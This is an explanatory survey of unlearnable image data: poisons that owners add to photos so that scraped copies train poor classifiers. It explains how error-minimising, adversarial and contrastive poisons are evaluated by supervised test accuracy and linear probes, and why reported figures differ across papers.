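# Testing whether poisoned training data is unlearnable: supervised accuracy, linear probes and repeated runs

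## Unlearnable data and the learners it is tested against

Unlearnable data is training data that its owner has altered slightly before release so that models trained on it do badly on ordinary examples. Most of the research concerns labelled photographs. The *data owner* adds a perturbation, called a *poison*, that changes the colour values of each image too little for a person to notice, and publishes the images with their labels unchanged. The *learner* is the party that trains on the released images.

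Unlearnable data is a response to scraping. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a private company that gathered more than three billion face images without consent to build commercial face recognition. Owners can sue, and the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. But as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, such measures mostly apply after the misuse. An owner controls an image only until its release, so poisoning is done before then.

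The usual example of a data owner is a person posting selfies, though companies may be the more practical case. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a social media firm that perturbs every user photo before displaying it, which would protect users and preserve the firm's data advantage over rivals who scrape. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds owners of valuable health care and finance datasets, who want a leaked copy to be worthless. The survey also distinguishes unlearnable data from three related techniques. Adversarial attacks perturb the images shown to a trained model. Backdoors plant a hidden trigger in a model but leave its behaviour on normal images unchanged. Machine unlearning removes the influence of data that a model has already learned from.

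*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) claims that networks trained on unlearnable data should do no better than random guessing on normal test images, which is 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. Tests of this claim usually measure *clean test accuracy*, the share of unperturbed test images that the trained model classifies correctly. Accuracy on the training images does not show whether the data is unlearnable, because networks typically fit poisoned images almost perfectly and fail only when the poison is absent.

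Most tests poison the whole training set. This setting favors the data owner most, since *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of earlier poisons disappears once a learner mixes the poisoned images with clean ones. The paper's own method is designed to remain effective after such mixing by raising the error that even an ideal classifier would make.

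### The optimisation problem and the perturbation limit

Write the training set as pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of image and label, the perturbation of image $i$ as $\delta_i$, and the network as $F$ with weights $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. Fowl and colleagues state the data owner's problem on two levels:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]$$

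$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

In the lower line, the learner trains a network on the poisoned images to minimize the loss. In the upper line, the owner chooses the perturbations from the permitted set $S$ that give the resulting network the largest average loss on clean images from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

Nobody solves this problem exactly for a deep network. Every change to $\delta$ changes the whole training run, so a gradient step on the upper problem would require differentiating through that run. Every practical poison is therefore an approximation or a heuristic. The formula also contains only one network and one loss, but the owner does not know the learner's architecture, starting weights or training routine, and cannot revise the images after release. If the learner minimises a different loss, the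 lower problem changes, and the $\delta$ that was optimal for the original loss is not guaranteed to work.

The set $S$ keeps the poison invisible. The usual limit is $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255$, which means that no colour value in the image may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. For a pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 45, red may range from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 37 to 53, so (208, 112, 50) is allowed and (209, 120, 45) is not. A red value of 250 could rise only to 255, the top of the scale. Each change is at most about 3% of the range, but the poison can change any number of values, including all 3,072 in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

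A poison can be *sample-wise*, with a separate $\delta_i$ for every image, or *class-wise*, with one $\delta_{y_i}$ shared by all images with the same label. A dataset of 50,000 images in ten classes needs 50,000 sample-wise perturbations but only ten class-wise ones. Class-wise poison therefore takes less computation, and an owner can add it to new images without computing anything further. But it is also easier to expose, because, as Yu and colleagues note, a learner who recovers the pattern from one leaked image can remove it from all the other images in that class.

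Giving every image in a class the same noise pattern has a large effect even when the pattern is random. Huang and colleagues found that random noise drawn separately for each image did almost nothing, while random noise drawn once per class prevented the network from learning useful features in the later part of training, although stopping early could still produce a usable model. Noise that is constant within a class predicts the label, so a network can reduce its training loss by fitting the noise instead of the image content.

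### Poisons aimed at supervised learning

A supervised learner trains the whole network on images and their labels, normally with the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The earlier poisons were all designed to work against this kind of learner.

*Error-minimising* poison is the method of Huang and colleagues. They replace the owner's maximisation with a second minimisation, so that weights and perturbations both work to lower the loss on the training set:

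$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

The procedure alternates between training a source network for a few steps and adjusting the perturbations. Each adjustment moves a perturbation slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips it to the limit $\epsilon$. This repeats until the source network makes almost no errors on the perturbed images. The reasoning is that a learner's network updates only in response to error, so if the perturbation has already removed most of the error, little signal remains for learning the content of the picture. The objective does not include clean images, so the method depends on failure on them arising as a side effect.

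To make *error-maximising*, or adversarial, poison, Fowl and colleagues train a network on clean data, freeze its weights, and then perturb each image so that the network misclassifies it. Freezing the weights reduces the two-level problem to one level. In the class-targeted version, every class has an assigned wrong class. For example, a photograph of a hen is perturbed so that the frozen network classifies it as an ostrich, but it keeps the label "hen". A network trained on these images then learns to associate ostrich features with the label "hen". Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling the poisoned images with the frozen network's wrong answers. Networks trained on the relabelled set did almost as well on clean images as networks trained on clean data, so the poisoned images contained plenty of usable information but had misleading labels.

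Huang and colleagues reported that sample-wise error-maximising noise could not stop a network from learning, but Fowl and colleagues later used it to push accuracy below random guessing. Huang and colleagues crafted the noise with a standard 20-step procedure, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and randomly augmented the images while crafting it. A poor result for one version of a poison is therefore weak evidence against that type of poison as a whole.

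*Hand-designed patterns* are made without optimising against a network. Yu and colleagues found that existing perturbations, taken on their own without the images, are almost linearly separable. A linear model could match the perturbations of five poisons to their labels with at least 91.5% accuracy, against 49.9% for clean images. So they built separable patterns directly, by drawing random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner per class, and reshaping the points into images. These patterns worked about as well as the optimised poisons. They took seconds to make for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, while earlier methods took dozens of hours.

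In the extreme case, *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changes a single pixel in each image, using the same position and colour for every image of a class. For each class of 32-by-32 images, the method searches 8,192 combinations of position and extreme colour and keeps the one that changes the images most, and most evenly. It needs no network. The change far exceeds the 8/255 limit, since turning the pixel (200, 120, 45) pure blue moves its values by 200, 120 and 210. The paper calls the poison unobtrusive because so little of the picture changes, and a comparison with bounded poisons has to allow for this different standard.

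Wu and colleagues also tested what networks learn from such data. They moved each perturbation onto an image from a different class. A network trained on one-pixel data predicted the perturbation's class in 72% of cases, while a network trained on clean data did so in about 10%, which is chance. This is good evidence for the *shortcut* explanation, in which a network relies on an easy feature that happens to predict the label and neglects harder ones.

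The linear-shortcut explanation is probably incomplete. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, found that linear classifiers trained on poisoned data still reach over 30% clean test accuracy on a ten-class task where deep networks drop to around 10%. If linear shortcuts fully explained the effect, the linear classifiers should be harmed at least as much. They also list poisons that are not especially separable, including adversarial poison, which is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Yu and colleagues. They propose instead that effective poisons lower the mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, between the features a network extracts from clean images and from poisoned ones.

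### Contrastive learning and contrastive poison

A classifier has two parts. The *encoder* $g$ turns an image into a vector of features, and the *linear head* $h$ turns the features into one score per class, so the full network is $f = h \circ g$. The most common network in this field is ResNet-18. Its encoder is a long stack of convolutional layers ending in an averaging step, and its head is the single fully connected layer that follows (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

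Supervised learning trains the encoder and the classifier together. *Contrastive learning* trains the encoder alone, without labels, by making its features similar across altered views of the same image. The learner uses labels only afterwards, commonly to fit a linear classifier on the frozen features (a linear probe). Four methods are common in tests of unlearnable data.

SimCLR is the plainest. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, take a batch of $N$ images and make two random views of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The encoder and a small extra network, the projection head, map each view to a vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of one image the loss is

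$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls when the two views lie close together and the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch, the negatives, lie far away. After training, the learner discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

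MoCo, introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), has a similar loss but draws its negatives from a queue of recent batches. A second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's, produces the vectors in the queue and keeps them consistent. BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), keeps the slow second network but uses no negatives. It trains one network to predict the slow network's output for another view of the same image. SimSiam, introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020), drops the slow network as well. Both views pass through the same encoder, and training treats one of the two outputs as a constant. Without that step, the encoder collapses to the same output for every image. BYOL and SimSiam are not strictly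 contrastive, but researchers working on poisoned data group them with the other two.

The poisons described so far may fail against a contrastive learner, because their patterns line up with the labels and the encoder never sees a label. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) showed that contrastive learners could still extract good features from data that had ruined supervised training, and proposed *contrastive poisoning*. This method keeps the alternating scheme of error-minimising poison but uses a contrastive loss, so the perturbation lets an encoder easily match views without learning what the image shows. Contrastive learners also alter their images far more heavily than supervised ones, and the cropping and recolouring may destroy a poison that wasn't designed for them. Contrastive poisoning therefore computes gradients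 through the augmentations and, for MoCo and BYOL, through both encoders.

Researchers disagree about whether contrastive poison also harms supervised learners. He and colleagues report that it does, while Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, describe it as ineffective against them. The question is difficult partly because contrastive poison can be class-wise, using labels to group the images, or sample-wise, without labels. Wang and colleagues instead made a poison for both kinds of learner by adding strong, contrastive-style augmentations to the error-minimising and error-maximising recipes. They did so because they had observed that supervised training with these augmentations also lowers the contrastive loss.

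### Datasets and vocabulary

Most of the evidence comes from two small datasets. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images and random guessing is right 1% of the time. For larger photographs, many papers use 100 classes of ImageNet, but they select the classes and images differently, so their scores are not automatically comparable. He and colleagues, in their work on contrastive poisoning, drew 100 classes at random and had about 131,700 images. Huang and colleagues took the first 100 classes and used a fifth of the images as their training set.

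*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family of networks that includes ResNet-18. Commonly, the owner crafts the poison on a ResNet-18 and the learner trains the same architecture. This match could make a poison look more effective than it is, so Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues also trained other architectures on the same poisoned images.

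Papers on unlearnable data use "attack" and "defence" in opposite senses. Fowl and colleagues call the data owner the poisoner or attacker and the learner the victim, while Huang and colleagues call the data owner the "defender". Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, treat poisoning as the defence and any effort to learn from the data as the attack. The data also has several names, including availability attacks, delusive attacks and unlearnable examples. From here on, the data owner poisons the data, the learner trains on it, and a *defence* is a step the learner takes, in preprocessing or in training, to learn from the data despite the poison.

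## Supervised test accuracy and its reference points

The supervised test simulates the simplest use of scraped images, which is to train a classifier on them without any precautions. A researcher poisons a standard training set, usually all of CIFAR-10's training images, and trains a randomly initialized network on the poisoned images with their correct labels. The researcher then measures the network's accuracy on clean test images. Lower accuracy means the poison worked better.

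### The training recipe

The score depends on the training recipe as well as on the poison. Wang and colleagues (2024), who give a fairly complete recipe, train a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 512 images. They minimise the cross-entropy loss by stochastic gradient descent. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts at 0.5 and falls along a cosine curve. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, is 0.9, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, is 0.0001. They augment the images only mildly, with random horizontal flips and with random crops after padding each side by 4 pixels. For CIFAR images they also shrink the filters in the network's first layer to 3 by 3 pixels and remove the pooling step that follows it.

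Ye and colleagues (2025) train the same architecture for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and decays by a factor of 0.1. They do not give the batch size or say when the rate drops. For their benchmark results, they refer readers to the training setup in *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which compares many poisons and defences under standard settings. Qin and colleagues give 200 epochs for CIFAR-10 in their main text but 50 in their appendix. In the appendix, the learning rate halves every 100 epochs, so it would never change in a 50-epoch run.

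Epoch counts can also be misleading because the number of weight updates per epoch depends on the batch size. With batches of 512, 200 epochs come to about 19,600 updates. If Ye and colleagues used the benchmark's batches of 128, their 100 epochs come to about 39,100 updates, twice as many, though each would be smaller.

### Clean training, chance and random noise

The first reference point is the accuracy of the same network trained by the same recipe on clean images. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy hardly varies between papers. Wang and colleagues report 95.5%, Ye and colleagues 94.11% and Qin and colleagues 94.32%. Clean accuracy is much lower on harder datasets, so a poison can reduce it by fewer points. Wang and colleagues report 77.4% on CIFAR-100 and 53.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64 images.

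Chance accuracy also differs between datasets. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), a new poison holds networks trained from scratch to 12.34% on CIFAR-10 and 9.92% on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network is barely above the 10% that guessing would score. The Tiny-ImageNet network is at about twenty times chance, which is only 0.5%, even though its lower accuracy looks better for the data owner.

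A simple way to allow for both reference points is to calculate how much of the normal gain over chance survives the poison:

$$r=\frac{a_{\text{poisoned}}-a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here each $a$ is accuracy on clean test data. Huang and colleagues report that sample-wise error-minimising poison reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.96% to 14.81% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy after poisoning is lower on CIFAR-100, but $r$ is higher, at about 20% compared with about 12% on CIFAR-10, so by this measure the poison is less effective on CIFAR-100.

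Networks can also score below chance. Wang and colleagues tested an adversarial poison crafted with several checkpoints of its source network, and the network trained on it classified only 230 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly (2.3%). Random guessing would get about 1,000 right, give or take 30. A network can be wrong that consistently only if it has learned something about the images and attached it to the wrong labels. A score near 10% therefore does not prove that a network learned nothing, since helpful and misleading features could cancel out. A network that gives every image the same label would also score 10%.

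The third reference point is training on images with random noise of the same size as the poison. Any perturbation degrades an image a little, and this control measures how much that degradation alone lowers accuracy. Huang and colleagues used it to show that sample-wise random noise hardly affects supervised learning. He and colleagues ran it for contrastive learning, scoring each encoder with a linear probe. With SimCLR, the noise lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.6% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. A drop of five points on CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence that a poison works. Wang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues include no random-noise row in their main tables of supervised scores, although most of the drops they report are far too large for degradation to explain.

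Noise can differ in size even when the limit is the same. He and colleagues draw each change uniformly from the range between −8/255 and 8/255, so the average size of a change is 4/255, while an optimised poison may change every colour value by the full 8/255. The limit also has a large effect on test accuracy. With one of Wang and colleagues' adversarial poisons, a supervised network scores 50.7% at a limit of 2/255, 19.7% at 4/255 and 9.2% at 8/255.

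The random noise should also take the same form as the poison, class-wise or sample-wise. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with one random pattern added per class, and its final test accuracy was 11.64%. So a researcher who compares an optimised class-wise poison with sample-wise random noise would credit the optimisation with an effect that almost any fixed pattern might have produced.

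### The same poison in different papers

Several papers have tested error-minimising poison and adversarial poison on a ResNet-18, with all of CIFAR-10 poisoned and perturbations limited to 8/255. Some of their scores are far apart, although these shared settings should make them close.

| Paper | Clean data | Error-minimising poison | Adversarial poison | Training described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
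| Huang and colleagues | 94.77% | 19.93% | not comparable | 60 epochs |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | not tabulated | 32.83% | 8.15% | 100 epochs, batch 128, rate 0.1 |
| He and colleagues | not tabulated | 19.9% | 8.7% | none for supervised learning |
| Qin and colleagues | 94.32% | 20.78% | 6.27% | 200 or 50 epochs, batch 128, rate 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 95.5% | not tabulated | 9.5% | 200 epochs, batch 512, rate 0.5 |
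| Ye and colleagues | 94.11% | 26.52% | 29.85% | 100 epochs, rate 0.1 |

The clean scores lie within 1.4 points of each other, but the scores for error-minimising poison spread over 13 points and those for adversarial poison over more than 23. The choice of test images cannot explain these spreads, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is only about 0.4 points at 20% accuracy. Adversarial poison is clearly stronger than error-minimising poison in Qin and colleagues' results but slightly weaker in Ye and colleagues', so a reader who saw only one of these papers could get the wrong idea of which poison to use.

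One likely cause of the different scores is that the papers did not train on the same poisoned images. Fowl and colleagues reported 6.25% test accuracy for their class-targeted adversarial poison. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, Fowl's group released only the untargeted version, which pushes images away from the right class without choosing a wrong one. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore remade the targeted poison with the published code and got 8.15%. They also made weaker versions, and accuracy rose to 11.59% with 100 optimisation steps instead of 250, and to 61.84% with 10. A weakly optimised copy could easily produce a score like Ye and colleagues' 29.85%, but nothing in their description shows that they used one.

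The name "adversarial poison" also covers targeted and untargeted versions, which can give different test accuracies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.5% with the targeted version and 9.6% with the untargeted one, but on CIFAR-100 it was 3.2% and 42.7%. He and colleagues do not say which version gave their 8.7%. Their 19.9% for error-minimising poison equals Huang and colleagues' figure after rounding, and He and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new network or reused that figure.

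The training recipes also differ. Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use different learning rates, schedules and numbers of epochs, and possibly different versions of the first layer. They may also have used different random seeds or reported accuracy at different points in training. Because these all vary together, nobody can attribute the 20-point gap between their adversarial scores to the learning rate, the schedule or the poison. Training on one saved set of poisoned images under both recipes, and then on both sets under one recipe, would separate the effect of the poison from the effect of the training, but none of these papers does this. In January 2026, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* noted that the field still had no unified criteria for evaluating unlearnability.

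Comparisons within one paper are safer because the recipe stays fixed, but the results can still depend on the network. Huang and colleagues trained four architectures on the same error-minimising poison. Three reached test accuracies between 18.89% and 20.25%, while VGG-11, an older and simpler design, reached 29.00%.

### Peak and final accuracy

Clean test accuracy can rise early in training on poisoned data and then collapse. Wang and colleagues measured it after each epoch and found that the network was somewhat usable in the first few epochs, before it had fitted the poisoned images, and that accuracy then fell quickly. A single score therefore depends on when the researcher measures accuracy. *Final accuracy* is the accuracy after the last epoch, and *peak accuracy* is the highest accuracy after any epoch.

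Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured both for 25 CIFAR-10 poisons. They trained for 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped tenfold at epoch 50. Some of their results were:

| Poison | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 250 steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Adversarial, 100 steps | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% |
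| Error-minimising, class-wise | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Four coloured blocks, class-wise | 24.51% | 11.45% |

The 250-step adversarial poison had the lowest final accuracy of all 25 poisons, but stopping training at epoch 8 would have given a network with 57.3% accuracy. Sample-wise error-minimising poison appears much less effective by final accuracy but much more effective by peak accuracy, because the network trained on it never did well at any point. The lowest peak came from a pattern of four coloured blocks per class, which requires no optimisation.

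Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, across the 25 poisons, those that the network fitted sooner tended to have lower peak accuracy. They measured how soon by the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5, a threshold they call arbitrary. The pattern may be because a network that fits the poison almost at once has little time to learn from the pictures first.

They recommend judging poisons by peak accuracy, arguing that learners stop early anyway. A practitioner normally sets some images aside, checks each version of the network on them and keeps the best one, without needing to know that the data is poisoned. This argument is weaker when the whole dataset is poisoned, because the images set aside then carry the poison too, and a network that relies on the poison will probably do well on them while it fails on clean images. To find epoch 8, the learner needs clean labelled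 images, though a few hundred would be enough to tell 57% accuracy from 8%. Peak accuracy on the clean test set is thus close to the best that early stopping could achieve under a given recipe, and a learner without clean images may get much lower accuracy.

Peak test accuracy also depends on the learning rate. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023), networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 with initial learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001 quickly reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy either did not rise or rose slightly and then fell. With a rate of 0.0001, the peak was much higher than with 0.01, even though clean data is hard to learn well at such a low rate. The paper concludes that the networks learn something useful from poisoned data but soon forget it. A researcher who measures the peak at a single, fairly high learning rate may therefore underestimate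 how much networks can learn from the data.

Different recipes may also explain a disagreement about error-minimising poison. Huang and colleagues found that it kept accuracy below 23% throughout training, and presented this as its advantage over random and adversarial noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used their code and measured peaks of about 33%. This is still far below the peak for adversarial poison, but the advantage is smaller than the original result implied. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues plotted accuracy for every epoch for error-minimising, adversarial and newer poisons, which avoids the choice between peak and final accuracy.

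### Partly poisoned data and the clean-only control

A data owner seldom controls everything that a learner trains on, and a small amount of clean data makes most poisons much less effective. Wang and colleagues tested supervised training with 95%, 90% and 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Their targeted adversarial poison, crafted with strong augmentations, limits a network to 9.2% accuracy when every image is poisoned. Accuracy rises to 82.1% with 2,500 clean images among the 50,000, 86.6% with 5,000 and 89.8% with 10,000. Their error-minimising poison remains slightly more effective when clean images are added, with accuracy rising from 18.9% when every image is poisoned to 75.6%, 82.2% and 87.6% at the same three levels. Qin and colleagues likewise found that the four poisons they tested in this way lost most of their effect at low poisoning rates.

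These results leave open whether the network learned anything from the poisoned images, since it might have learned everything from the clean ones. The *clean-only control* addresses this by training on the clean portion alone. The poisoned images helped if adding them raises accuracy above the control, and did harm if adding them lowers it. Wang and colleagues do not report this control. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 250 images per class would probably fall well short of 82%, which suggests that the poisoned images helped, but their results cannot confirm it.

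He et al. do include the clean-only control, for SimCLR encoders scored with a linear probe. With 90% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, an encoder trained on only the 5,000 clean images reaches 70.6% accuracy. Adding the other 45,000 images with class-wise contrastive poison raises this to 76.5%, and adding the same images with sample-wise contrastive poison lowers it to 59.1%. An encoder trained on the full clean dataset reaches 91.8%.

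Comparing the two poisons only with the full clean dataset would hide whether the poisoned images are better or worse than no images at all. Relative to that dataset, accuracy falls by 15.3 points with the class-wise poison, 32.7 with the sample-wise poison, and 21.2 when the 45,000 images are removed. Including the class-wise poisoned images thus raises accuracy by 5.9 points over leaving them out, though clean images would raise it more. Including the sample-wise poisoned images lowers it by 11.5 points.

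Part of the 5.9-point gain from the class-wise images could come from extra weight updates. If every encoder trains for the same number of epochs, a run on 5,000 images makes about a tenth as many updates as a run on 50,000. He and colleagues train for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and do not say whether they lengthened the clean-only runs to compensate. Extra updates would not explain the sample-wise result, since that encoder did worse despite them.

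The harm from the sample-wise poison shrinks as the clean share grows. With half of the data poisoned, the control reaches 85.2% accuracy and the mixture 83.7%. With 20% or less poisoned, the two differ by at most a point in either direction, which could just be variation between seeds. The class-wise mixture has higher accuracy than the control at every ratio tested.

Zhang and colleagues reported a supervised version of this experiment in November 2025. To test whether their poison survives mixing with clean images, they kept half of the CIFAR-10 training set clean. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% test accuracy. Adding the other half with Huang and colleagues' error-minimising poison gave 92.51%, and adding it with their own poison gave 69.68%. They describe the fall from 95.12% for the full clean dataset to 69.68% as a 27% drop, and the clean half alone as over 30% better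 than the mixture. Both figures are relative changes, and the gaps in percentage points are 25.4 and 21.5. The clean score is slightly inconsistent, since their comparison of architectures lists 95.04% for ResNet-18 and 95.12% for the deeper ResNet-34, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

The clean half alone reaches 91.16% accuracy, and a second half of entirely clean images would add only about 4 points. The error-minimising images added 1.35 points, roughly a third of that. This estimate is rough because it rests on one small difference and the numbers of updates may have been unequal, but it shows why a small gain is poor evidence that poisoned data is useless when the clean portion is large. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) nonetheless reports similarly small gains from adding poisoned images to clean ones and takes them as a sign that networks learn little from the poisoned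 images. The control can be more informative when clean images are scarce, as in He and colleagues' test with 90% of the data poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues' own poison clearly did harm. They do not say whether 69.68% is a peak or a final accuracy. The difference matters more in a mixed dataset, where a learner who knows that some images are clean can use them to decide when to stop training. A learner who could tell the two halves apart could also discard the poisoned half and return to 91.16%, so the extra damage lasts only while the learner cannot identify the poisoned images or does not think to look for them.

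## The linear probe on a frozen encoder

A contrastive encoder outputs features instead of class predictions, so it has no test accuracy of its own. Researchers instead fit a linear probe to the frozen features and measure the probe's accuracy on clean test images. The SimCLR accuracies given so far all come from probes.

### Definition and origin

For an image $x$, let $g(x)$ be the vector of features from the frozen encoder. The probe computes

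$$p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W g(x)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{softmax}(s)_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per class and $b$ has one offset per class, so $Wg(x)+b$ is a list of class scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the probe predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy loss and keeps the encoder $g$ fixed. A ResNet-18 encoder outputs 512 features, so a CIFAR-10 probe has 5,120 weights and 10 offsets, while the encoder has about 11 million weights.

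The linear probe comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which examined how suitable the features at each layer of a supervised network were for classification. Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear classifier, or probe, to every layer. They compared the probes to thermometers because the probes take measurements at many points without influencing the network. Tests of poisoned data usually need only one probe, on the encoder's final features.

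### From encoder training to a score

The encoder comes first and takes most of the computing time. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, He and colleagues train contrastive encoders without labels for 1,000 epochs in batches of 512, or about 98,000 weight updates. The learning rate starts at 0.5 for SimCLR, 0.3 for MoCo and 1.0 for BYOL. Training one encoder takes 8 to 10 hours on four graphics cards. For ImageNet-100, they train for 200 epochs. Wang and colleagues use the same number of epochs and the same learning rates, and add SimSiam with a rate of 0.1.

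The researcher then freezes the encoder. In a ResNet, this means fixing both the weights and the running averages of features kept by the batch normalisation layers. If these averages keep updating, the features drift while the probe is learning from them. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) therefore holds the averages fixed too. Keeping label information out of the encoder matters more than the order of the steps. Chen and colleagues got similar accuracy when they trained the linear classifier during SimCLR training and blocked its gradients from reaching the encoder.

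He and colleagues then train the linear layer on the 50,000 labelled clean training images, while Wang and colleagues use the labelled poisoned ones. This difference matters a great deal for some poisons. Both groups measure final accuracy on the 10,000 clean test images. Under He and colleagues' procedure, a SimCLR encoder trained on clean CIFAR-10 scores 91.8%, and one trained on images with sample-wise contrastive poison scores 44.9%.

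### The training schedule

He et al. train the probe for 100 epochs using stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, no weight decay and a batch size of 512. On CIFAR, they start the learning rate at 1.0 and multiply it by 0.2 at epochs 60, 75 and 90.

| Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| First 60 | 1.0 |
| Next 15 | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Next 15 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Last 10 | 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008 |

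The learning rates over all 100 epochs sum to 63.68, and the first 60 epochs contribute 60 of that, or 94%. The last 40 epochs mainly let the weights settle, so a probe that is still far from its best weights at epoch 60 is unlikely to reach them.

Wang and colleagues use the same length and the same three reductions, but change the starting rate in two cases. For SimSiam encoders they start at 5.0, so the four rates are 5.0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.04. On ImageNet-100 they start at 10.0, as He and colleagues do, so the rates are 10.0, 2.0, 0.4 and 0.08.

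Apart from such exceptions, the schedule stays the same for every encoder. He et al. state that they use one set of probe settings for all contrastive algorithms. This prevents uneven tuning from causing differences in accuracy. A researcher who has designed a poison would like the clean encoder to score high and the poisoned one low, and could exaggerate the gap, even unintentionally, by tuning the clean encoder's probe more carefully.

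The same training schedule can suit one encoder and not another. If a probe on a poisoned encoder has not converged after 100 epochs, its accuracy will probably be too low, and the poison will look more harmful than it is. Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear classifier with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the probe cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum, but gradient descent can still take a long time to converge.

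The size of the features shows how this could happen. Suppose that two encoders are identical except that one outputs features $c$ times as large. Its probe can make the same predictions with weights $c$ times smaller, so the two encoders are equally useful. Their probes do not learn at the same speed, however. Writing $V=cW$ for the equivalent weights on the unscaled features, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

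$$V_{t+1}=V_t-\eta\,c^2\,\nabla_V\mathcal{L}(V_t)$$

Scaling the encoder's features by a factor $c$ changes the probe's effective learning rate from $\eta$ to $c^2\eta$. If the features are one fifth as large, a rate of 1.0 acts like a rate of 0.04. SimCLR's loss depends on the angles between vectors and not on their lengths, so it doesn't directly fix the size of the encoder's features, and poisoning could change that size. The features can also vary much more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent even if their average size is right.

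### Evidence on learning rate and length

The clearest experiment on probe length is in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, by Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019). They trained encoders on ImageNet, without class labels, to predict how far an image had been rotated. They then trained probes with batches of 2,048 and a learning rate of 0.1. They cut the rate tenfold for the first time after 30, 120 or 480 epochs and trained for 40 more, so the runs lasted 70, 160 and 520 epochs. Accuracy was still improving after many epochs, and the longest run scored highest. Encoders trained on other tasks gave similar results.

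This experiment shows that a probe can be under-trained, but it doesn't directly estimate the size of the effect on CIFAR. Kolesnikov and colleagues varied how long they trained the probe but not the initial learning rate, and a higher rate might have reached the same accuracy sooner. They also trained their encoders on clean images.

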